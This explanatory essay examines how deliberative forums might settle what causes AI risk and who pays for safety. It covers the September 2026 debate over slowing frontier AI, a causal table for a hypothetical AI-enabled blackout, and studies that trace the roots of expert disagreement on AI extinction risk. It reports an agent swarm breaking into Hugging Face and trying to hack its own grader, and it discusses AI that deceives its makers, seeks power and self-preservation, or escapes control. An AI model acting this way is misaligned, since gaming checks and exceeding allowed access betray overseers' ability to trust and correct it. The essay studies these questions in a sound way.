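# Deliberative forums on AI risk: agreeing on what causes the danger and on who should bear the cost of safety

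## Why the cause of a risk and the cost of reducing it have to be settled together

A deliberative forum is a body whose members exchange reasons under set rules before they reach a judgment. Scientific panels that advise governments are one example. Another is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed such forums to help people act together on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). To do so, a society has to settle what causes those dangers and who should bear the cost of reducing them.

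Experts can't easily settle what causes a risk while leaving politicians to decide who bears the cost of reducing it. An explanation of the cause nearly always implies that somebody should behave differently, which means giving up money, time or advantage. People anticipate that loss, and it influences whether they accept the explanation. A public dispute in September 2026 about how fast AI should advance followed this pattern.

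### The September 2026 dispute over pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models' capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems now help to build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of software agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival company, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded the agents' work. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

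He proposed three steps: independent evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters in Ireland that "very negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Beijing also objected, but for different reasons.

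The debate rested on several explanations of the danger, each with its own idea of who should bear the cost of safety. Amodei partly blamed a race between firms, in which commercial incentives push each company to take less care than it otherwise would. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic days earlier, partly supported this explanation. According to an opinion piece in Eunews by the citizens' movement Eumans, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but the pressure to skip steps troubled him. If racing firms are the cause, the leading developers should bear the cost together, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to the rest. Amodei therefore wanted exemptions from antitrust law. Critics doubted that the cost would fall on the leaders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would stifle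 new companies and leave rich incumbents in place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Trump saw AI as a race between states. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and on that view an American slowdown would hurt the United States and help China. Amodei partly agreed. He wrote in an essay that democracies could slow down only as far as the American lead over China allowed, and he asked for tighter controls on advanced chips, which would give American developers more time by holding back Chinese ones. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier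 AI* that the rivalry between states serves as an excuse for the rivalry between firms, because American companies and officials resist binding rules on the ground that China would win.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, stressed misuse. He wrote that "hostile forces" could turn AI against China's political system, and that "certain nations and organizations" could already find software flaws on a scale that threatened Chinese infrastructure. On his account, the foreign states and companies that hold models with this ability have the duty to act. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put the duty on developers everywhere, because whether a model can help with a cyberattack depends on the safeguards they build and how they test them.

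If the warnings are exaggerated, nobody should pay for a slowdown. Trump could have supported this view by citing Anthropic's own risk assessment, which the company had raised in August only from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. But if this view is wrong, the victims of the next incident bear the loss.

### One attack and the places to stop it

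A capability risk arises from what an AI system can do, such as help with a cyberattack or evade human control. A causal diagnosis is an account of what produces a risk and through which steps, and so of where someone could stop it. A safety burden is anything someone gives up to make AI safer, whether money, time, revenue, other benefits or access.

Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Criminals then use it to break into an electricity company's control systems and black out a city. The blackout depends on every step in the table below, so stopping any one of them would prevent it.

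| Step towards the harm | How to stop it there | Who bears the safety burden |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a model with strong hacking skills | Slow the training until safeguards are ready | The developer and its investors; everyone who is waiting for the model's other uses |
| The criminals get access to it | Vet customers; guard the model's files against theft | The developer; honest users who fail the vetting |
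| The model helps them | Train it to refuse; watch for abuse | The developer; security staff whose legitimate requests meet a refusal |
| They find an open flaw in the company's systems | Find and repair the flaw first, perhaps with the same model | Software makers; the electricity company and, through their bills, its customers |
| The power goes off and stays off | Keep the means to restart the grid from nothing | Taxpayers and customers; without preparation, the people in the dark |

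The measures in the first three rows act on the model itself or on access to it. One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes work by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argue that such measures are becoming less workable because computing costs fall so fast that a few large companies cannot keep a dangerous capability from others for long. They propose a framework for a society in which the capability has already spread. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence keeps such a use from doing harm, and remedy limits the damage once harm has begun. In the blackout, repairing the flaw is defence and restarting the grid is remedy.

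Removing any one step would have prevented the blackout, so every party in the right-hand column can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented it. Identifying the causes narrows down who might pay but doesn't determine which of them should. To decide that, a society needs further premises about who was at fault, who profits, or who can stop the harm at the lowest cost.

Causal claims also determine how large a burden is. Chinese AI developers are six to seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, which estimates that they would trail by thirteen to fourteen months if they could not follow American work closely. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved. If American companies held each new model back for six months longer,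 Chinese developers would go without new models to learn from for about as long, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. Someone who accepts these estimates will find the burden of a slowdown bearable. Opponents of a slowdown commonly assume that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed and overtake, and anyone who thinks those developers advance independently will find a slowdown ruinous. This disagreement is about how much Chinese progress depends on American work, although it may sound like one about how much to sacrifice.

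### A diagnosis that starts further down the chain

The laboratory heads concentrate on what models can do and how fast they improve. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) starts instead with what happens after a new capability appears. Its chart plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI chief executives take that power seriously but neglect the bottlenecks. They take both seriously themselves, calling advanced AI transformative but expecting the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They see alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, as only one of many defences. They consider resilience, a society's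 ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected.

The position has moved somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* put the large economic and social effects decades away. It warned that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a powerful but ordinary technology. By November 2026, the three researchers wanted evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other things.

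In the blackout case, this diagnosis shifts effort towards repairing flaws and restarting the grid. Many utilities, hospitals and public agencies then bear the burden, although they did not build the model and do not profit from it. The diagnosis fits some harms better than others. Slow institutions protect people when a new capability has no effect without the institutions' cooperation, as when an employer must reorganise a whole firm before it can replace its staff. But a swarm of agents can break into computers without anyone's cooperation, and an electricity company that is slow to change is easier to attack. Slow institutions therefore offer weak protection against cyberattacks, which is also a good reason to spend on resilience early.

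Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei's diagnosis from the opposite side, complaining in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If careful work is not enough, Amodei's plan would impose too small a burden.

### Arguing, bargaining and voting

People can sometimes agree on a safety measure while disagreeing about the danger. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies at the end of September, about two weeks after he had dismissed the warnings. The accord covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump and the companies didn't have to agree on the danger first, but the accord required little compared with what Amodei was asking for. People find it much harder to accept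 a year's delay or the loss of a profitable product when they reject the proposer's account of the danger.

The political theorist Jon Elster distinguished two ways in which people who disagree can talk their way to a joint decision. They can argue, giving reasons that should persuade only if the claim is true or the principle sound, or they can bargain, making threats and promises that work if the others find them credible. September's dispute involved a good deal of both. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development is an argument, and evidence could refute it whoever makes it. Chip controls are a bargaining resource, and they put pressure on Beijing whether or not Amodei is right about the danger. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society pointed to the tension between the two when she asked, in the KPBS report, what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it from China while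 restricting China's access to computing power.

Bargainers also tend to present their interests as principles. David Sacks, an ally of Trump, suspected AI executives of this when he urged them to stop calling their slowdown "purely altruistic". Elster thought even insincere appeals to principle do some good, because a speaker who has claimed to speak for everyone finds it awkward to then demand a private advantage.

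A forum is deliberative to the extent that its rules favour argument over bargaining. Members hear the same evidence, everyone gets time to speak, anyone who makes a claim has to answer questions about it, and people can change their minds without being penalised. They may still vote at the end. By this standard the September exchange hardly counts, since the parties spoke through posts and press conferences and none had to answer another. Musk's reply to Amodei was three words long. Bargaining is fine when the facts are clear and only interests conflict. But its outcome depends on leverage, and the residents of a city that might lose power have very little.

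### Experts who share a causal account

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas described how arguments about causes can change what governments do. He wrote about epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to these networks for help with problems they do not understand. When the experts explain how a cause leads to harm, governments may see their own interests differently, for example because a state that learns it will suffer too has a new reason to pay.

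Protection of the ozone layer was one of Haas's cases. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, draws on the same history in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave governments common definitions and a place to compare data, but set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Within weeks researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years later the Montreal Protocol imposed binding limits. Miailhe recommends the same order for AI. The precedent is an imperfect match, though, because instruments could measure the ozone hole, while nobody can yet measure loss of control over AI before it happens.

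A model of a two-player race suggests that shared beliefs about what causes the danger might slow the race where pressure would not. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this model, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to assess Amodei's essay. The model has four parameters: the capability gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on their values, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Amodei's essay assumes that the leader faces the last case, and he proposes chip controls in response. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting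 its chip supply does not have that effect. If the model is roughly right, Beijing's beliefs about what causes the danger matter more to American safety than its stock of chips.

AI has no single epistemic community that could supply a shared diagnosis. The laboratory heads agree on a good deal, but Kapoor and colleagues hold different causal beliefs and have expertise of their own. Haas also argued that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs. It is hard to be confident that chief executives preparing to sell shares to the public would withdraw.

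### Fair procedure, fair division and legitimacy

Suppose a forum of citizens from a few rich countries hears good evidence about the hacking model, gives every member an equal say, and decides that only vetted organisations in those countries may use it. The procedure is fair to the forum's members, but it places a heavy burden on a hospital in an unrepresented country that needed the model to find flaws in its own systems and had no say in the decision. The decision fails on distributive fairness, which is the just division of costs and benefits. Conversely, a single official who consults nobody can happen to divide them justly.

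A decision is legitimate if its standing gives people reason to accept it even when they disagree with it, as people who lost an election have reason to pay a tax they consider unjust. A fair procedure and a tolerable division of the burden help, but they are not enough if the body had no right to decide for the people it binds. Karpf objects to Amodei on these grounds. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but does not accept that the industry should police itself.

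Dividing the cost fairly can sometimes damage legitimacy. Most people would say that AI companies should pay for their own inspection, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. But Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when the laboratories hire them and define the thresholds they apply. They would instead ask a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, how fast AI development should proceed.

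## Taking an argument about AI risk apart to find the disagreement

People who argue about AI risk usually disagree about several things. Amodei and Trump, for example, disagreed about the danger, the effects of a slowdown, and perhaps how much risk is worth running to win a race. To help such people, a forum has to know which of these differences causes the others. Evidence could settle a dispute about the effects of a slowdown, but it won't help two people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

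Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, developed a method that uses people's public statements to find the source of a disagreement. They posted the study in December 2025 and revised it heavily in September 2026. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours and have featured many of the best-known people in AI.

### From a conversation to a root divergence

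The method starts with a transcript. Language models summarise what a guest said about AI, pick out the guest's conclusions and list the premises that support each one. They also add any unstated premises the argument needs. For example, if a guest argues that we should stop building AI because it will soon outperform people at everything, the missing premise is that being outperformed would be bad. Filling such gaps requires assuming that the guest is trying to be coherent, though not that the guest is sincere.

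Every premise then gets one of five labels. The examples in this table are invented.

| Premise type | What it asserts | Example | What could help when people disagree about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Today's models sometimes deceive their users | Checking the evidence |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI will run most companies by 2035 | Asking what would bring it about; agreeing on early signs to watch for |
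| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Competition makes companies cut safety testing | A critical test, for which the rival explanations predict different results |
| Definitional | What a word covers | An AI that cannot act by itself is only a tool | Agreeing on a definition |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | A 1% chance of extinction is too high | Negotiation |

In this scheme, a forecast comes without an explanation. Truong and colleagues found that forecasts about extinction nearly always rested on an unstated causal belief, so it makes sense to ask for that belief before arguing about dates. The idea of matching the remedy to the source of a disagreement is older than the podcast study. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) argued in *Decoding cultural conflicts* that people can come into conflict even when their interests agree, because they interpret the same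 information differently, and that resolving such a conflict should start with diagnosing it.

Next, the models compare an optimist's argument and a pessimist's argument on the same topic to find divergences, the points where conflicting premises help to explain the opposite conclusions. They classify a divergence as derivative if it depends on another, and as a root divergence if it would remain even after the two people settled all their other disagreements. If a facilitator works only on a derivative disagreement, it will probably come back, because the disagreement it depends on is still unresolved.

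### Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Fridman interviewed him, concluded that stories in which a superintelligence suddenly appears, escapes control and kills everyone are implausible. He argued that human-level AI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people can control an AI's behaviour through its design. He compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades of small improvements. This comparison depends on two causal premises that he left unstated and the models added: AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies, and gradual progress leaves time for it.

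Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concluded that the risks of superintelligent AI are probably catastrophic and that nobody can adequately control them. The models found 31 premises in his argument, compared with 12 in LeCun's. He argued that modern AI gets its abilities from a training process that researchers poorly understand, so its dangers are unpredictable. He also argued that no test can prove that a system is not deceiving its makers, and that one failure could be fatal to humanity. He thought a pause was necessary but infeasible.

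The first version of the study allowed each pair only one root disagreement. For this pair, the root was that LeCun claims people can control AI through design, while Yampolskiy claims that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. Their disagreement over jet engines follows from this one. Gradual improvement worked for engines because engineers survived the early failures and learned from them, but Yampolskiy doubts that people would get a second chance with an AI they could not control. The revised version allows several roots, and the models using it found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them roots.

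The models labelled the control dispute factual, which is doubtful. Nobody could look up whether people can control a superintelligence, because no superintelligence existed when the men spoke. LeCun's claim is about what design can bring about, which better fits the study's definition of a causal premise. If the label is wrong, someone who relies on it will search for records that do not exist when they should be devising a test.

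### What the guests disagree about

The revised study covers 1,943 conclusions about AI. Truong and colleagues chose three debates in which to compare opposed arguments: extinction, jobs, and relationships with AI companions. The table shows each type's average share of the root divergences.

| Type of root divergence | Extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
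| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Guests in the extinction debate often cited facts, but relatively few of their root disagreements were about them. Factual premises made up 39% of all premises but 19% of root disagreements, compared with 29% and 40% for causal premises. Conflicts over values made up 16% of all disagreements but 11% of root disagreements, so some of them followed from disagreements about something else.

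Much of the disagreement about causes was over how fast AI could gain decisive abilities and whether engineers can build motives into it. Twelve guests gave the most common pessimistic account, that a far more capable AI with the wrong goals would seek resources and its own survival, and would push humanity aside. Ten optimists argued instead that progress was narrow and gradual and that general intelligence might need major breakthroughs. Some of the interviews date from 2018, and AI has since become much more general, which weakens that argument. Eight optimists thought the danger came from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own.

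The main question about jobs was whether AI would affect employment as earlier technologies had. Those technologies destroyed many jobs but created more, and optimists expected AI to do the same. Pessimists thought that AI might also do the new jobs. Employment figures can eventually settle much of this disagreement, but no one can expect data to settle as much of the disagreement about extinction.

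Values mattered more in the debate on companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion chatbot Replika, said that 80% of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the figure, but he thought real human interaction was preferable and replacing it was undesirable. Better measurements of users' moods would not resolve that disagreement. The sample is small, though, and evaluative premises were also common in these arguments overall. Their share of the roots of disagreement was about four percentage points higher than their share of all premises, a difference well within the margin of error.

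Many guests with opposite attitudes did not contradict each other. One guest may be pleased that AI makes goods cheaper while another worries that people without work lose their sense of purpose, and both can be right. Only 833 of the 2,358 opposed pairs on jobs reached the analysis of conflicts, and only 255 of 1,030 on companionship. On extinction, 7,477 of 9,182 did, so there the two sides were usually arguing about the same thing.

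### How far to trust the result

The most serious doubt concerns values that nobody stated. In the first version of the study, guests left more than 90% of their evaluative premises unstated. Truong and colleagues take this as a sign that the speakers considered those premises uncontroversial. They can also reply that the models supply unstated values, so the comparison includes them too.

The example of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows that this reply only partly works. In the first version, LeCun's argument has no evaluative premises. Yampolskiy's has five, all supplied by the models, which say that extinction, extreme suffering and the loss of human purpose or power are bad. Hardly anyone would disagree. The two men might well disagree about how much risk a cure for cancer would justify, or about who may take that risk on everyone's behalf, but neither argument depends on an answer, so the models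 did not supply one. The method finds the values that an argument requires, but a person can hold others that matter more to a decision.

The two versions of the study also differ on how common value disputes are. In the first, evaluative premises were 1.2% of the roots on extinction and none of those on jobs. In the revision, which had more conclusions and several roots per pair, these shares rose to 11.1% and 6.7%. The share of definitional roots on extinction fell from 17% to 4%, while the causal, forecast and factual shares hardly changed. On jobs, where the first version had only 39 pairs, forecasts replaced causes as the largest group. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most of the guests' disagreement about extinction is over causes and forecasts, but the exact share of value disputes deserves little weight.

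The language models' judgments are also open to doubt. Two models worked separately and a third compared their answers. The first two found the same conflict in about 74% of cases on extinction, and they agreed on exactly which premises clashed in 60%. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had reservations about only four. But they didn't check the later steps, which find a conflict, label it and decide whether it is a root, and the central finding depends on those. Models can also agree because they share a bias. In earlier tests, Koçak and colleagues found that language models diagnosed written conflicts nearly as well as people did but attributed them to causal beliefs too often. The same bias here would inflate the causal category, which came out largest.

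A single guest's argument appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of pairs are not independent observations. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction. The share of causal premises was still between 6 and 17 percentage points higher among the roots than among the premises.

The choice of podcast is harder to correct for. Truong and colleagues concede that the guests are not a random sample of the public, but argue that such influential people shape what the public thinks. In the first version, 88% of the guests were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. Hospital managers and electricity customers, who would bear part of the burden, were not typical guests. Industry leaders reached optimistic conclusions more often than academics did. Because the method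 requires only coherence, it cannot be used to distinguish a sincere causal theory from one that suits an executive's interests.

The automated method also does not judge whether an argument is good. *Why They Disagree* identifies where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree but leaves open who is right. Philosophers who work by hand cover far fewer arguments but can also evaluate them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs and criticises just three: that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, that the problem is human frailty, and that people will have checkpoints at which they can intervene. A forum could use machines to find the disputed premise and people to examine it.

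Telling people the diagnosis can also backfire. Truong and colleagues mention an experiment by Guilbeault and others (2024) in which participants became less open to an opponent's arguments after learning that the opponent thought differently. They suspect that the information made people see the opponent as a member of another group. A facilitator would be wiser to name the disputed premise than to tell the two sides that they think differently.

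### Whether sceptics have simply not heard the arguments

Field (2025) looked for another explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many did not know basic ideas from safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar.

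Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowing about the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read safety research or make a career of it. And a sceptic could argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

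Field also ran a more direct test, giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. These included a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not discuss extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear introduction should have changed them more, although a few minutes of reading is not much. Other researchers have had sceptics and concerned experts debate for months. Field's sample is also limited, since only about one in ten of the 1,090 people he wrote to replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers.

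The survey does support a division between two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first version of *Why They Disagree* describes nearly the same division among the podcast's guests. Some saw AI as something people design, and others saw it as something that emerges from a process nobody fully controls. Both findings are more believable because a questionnaire and an analysis of interviews produced such similar results.

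Truong and colleagues think that experiments or simulations can address some causal questions, such as the effects of regulation. Research can at least narrow the possibilities on how reliable safeguards are. They expect evidence to be of little help in settling whether danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes from the people who misuse it. For such questions, they suggest recording the rival accounts and making plans that would work tolerably under either.

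### Drawing the causes together

LeCun and Yampolskiy gave separate interviews, and neither had to answer the other. With an older technique, opponents can work on the same sheet of paper. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod drew "cognitive maps" of the causal claims policymakers made in documents, to see what those claims implied. Researchers later used such maps to compare the views of people in conflict, including members of a management team and parties to environmental disputes.

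*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends causal mapping for general-purpose AI and explains the steps. Participants write down events connected with an unwanted outcome, each in its own box. They group similar events and draw arrows from causes to effects, then look for boxes with many arrows and for feedback loops. In the blackout example from the previous section, someone might draw an arrow from "attacks increase" to "companies buy more AI for defence", another from there to "developers earn more", and a third to "developers train stronger models". If stronger models then lead to more attacks, the loop is complete. A participant who rejects the loop has to say which arrow is wrong, which starts a discussion much better than a general complaint about alarmism would.

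*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) also recommends the technique, especially for competition between developers, where many causes interact. It cites two examples from AI risk. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) mapped milestones on the way to transformative AI, and Losi (2023) mapped feedback loops in its regulation. These are useful precedents, but a forum's map would have to be more ambitious, because the people drawing it would disagree about whether the danger exists.

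*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests how to organise the session, though it deals with a much smaller system. It describes three-hour workshops about Avola, which is listed in a register of algorithms. The researchers first interviewed people and drafted a map from the register entry and internal documents. Workshop participants then marked up large paper copies, and the researchers used their comments in a safety analysis of the whole system. Starting with a draft saves time, but it lets whoever drew it decide what participants discuss in the first hour. For a subject as disputed as AI risk, it would be fairer for each side to bring its own draft.

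A standard causal map gives no probabilities, so two people can agree on every arrow and still differ enormously about how worried to be. Truong and colleagues add that such maps are often drawn as if everyone valued the outcomes alike. But research on risk perception suggests that experts tend to judge a risk by expected deaths, while the public gives more weight to whether it could be catastrophic or uncontrollable and whether it falls unfairly on some people.

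That last consideration is already about who bears the cost, and the podcast study can easily mislead on this point because it compares opinions about whether AI is dangerous. Two people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about whether developers, taxpayers or hospitals should pay to prevent it. The guests sometimes discussed such questions. The two evaluative roots in the comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio both concerned what is owed to people whom AI harms. On jobs, some guests thought income support would make losing work acceptable, while one feared that power-seeking groups would capture any central system for paying it.

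These disputes are likely to be harder to resolve than the ones about causes. In the *Decoding cultural conflicts* experiments, people read descriptions of conflicts and judged how likely the parties were to resolve them. They were more pessimistic when the parties' moral beliefs clashed than when their causal beliefs did, and most pessimistic when both clashed.

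## Structured debate between experts who disagree

People who discuss AI risk in separate interviews can ignore each other's best points. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on the evidence that would change their minds, often with a neutral moderator. The method suits disputes that a study can settle. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested three hypotheses about how political ideology relates to people's willingness to revise their beliefs, and could do so immediately, with 6,181 participants. Nobody can run such a test on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so opponents in that dispute can only look for earlier events that would change their minds and wait to see whether they happen.

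The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, first brought the two sides together in a competition. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have made the two groups' forecasts converge, but did not. Rose Hadshar reports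 that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics thought the participants had not argued enough. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time. The institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which is a good test of that explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, described the project in 2024, and the journal Risk Analysis published a version of the paper in 2025.

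Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. The organisers began looking for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant for 31.

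Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or almost no economy. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other participants' forecasts were higher.

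### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement, starting with misunderstanding. At the end of the project, they asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the sceptics' answers matched those of the concerned group well. Both groups listed the sceptical arguments as being that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, they listed the arguments that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to align it, and that competition tempts developers to be careless.

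A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with the argument that human survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this argument out when they summarised the concerned group's case. They could repeat most of their opponents' arguments, but they may have missed the assumption behind them. The study is therefore better evidence against ignorance as the cause of the disagreement than against subtler misunderstandings. It also strengthens Field's finding that short readings about AI risk hardly changed experts' opinions, since 80 hours is a much fairer test of whether opinions change than a few minutes.

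### How much a crux is worth

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened. Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and chose the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely it was to occur and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the crux did not occur.

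They then used two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. It is high when an answer that would change the person's forecast a lot is reasonably likely. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. A negative value means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

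In an invented example, the crux is whether evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in AI models by 2030. A concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of this discovery at 25%. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 35% if the discovery occurred and lower it to 15% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of the discovery at 2%. He would raise his forecast of catastrophe to 2% if the discovery occurred. If it did not, his forecast would have to be (0.12% − 0.02 × 2%) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.08%.

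| | Now | If the crux occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 33.0 | 14.9 |

If the evaluators find the ability, both people become more worried, but the gap widens because she moves 15 points and he moves less than two. If they do not find it, the gap narrows because she drops five points and he has almost no room to drop. Narrowing is more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combine two people's probabilities for a crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here that is √(1/3 × 2/98), or about 0.082, which gives a 7.6% chance that the evaluators find the ability. The expected gap is then 0.076 × 33.0 + 0.924 × 14.9, or about 16.3 points.

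Each expects the other's forecast to change on average, but not their own. Based on her probabilities, his forecast will rise to 0.56% on average, and based on his, hers will fall to 15.4%. Anyone who expected their own forecast to change on average would already have a reason to change it. One sceptic in the project saw roughly an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was too low and raised it tenfold.

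The study's measures use logarithms, which give changes at very low probabilities more weight than percentage points do. If a forecast moves from q to p, the information gained is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

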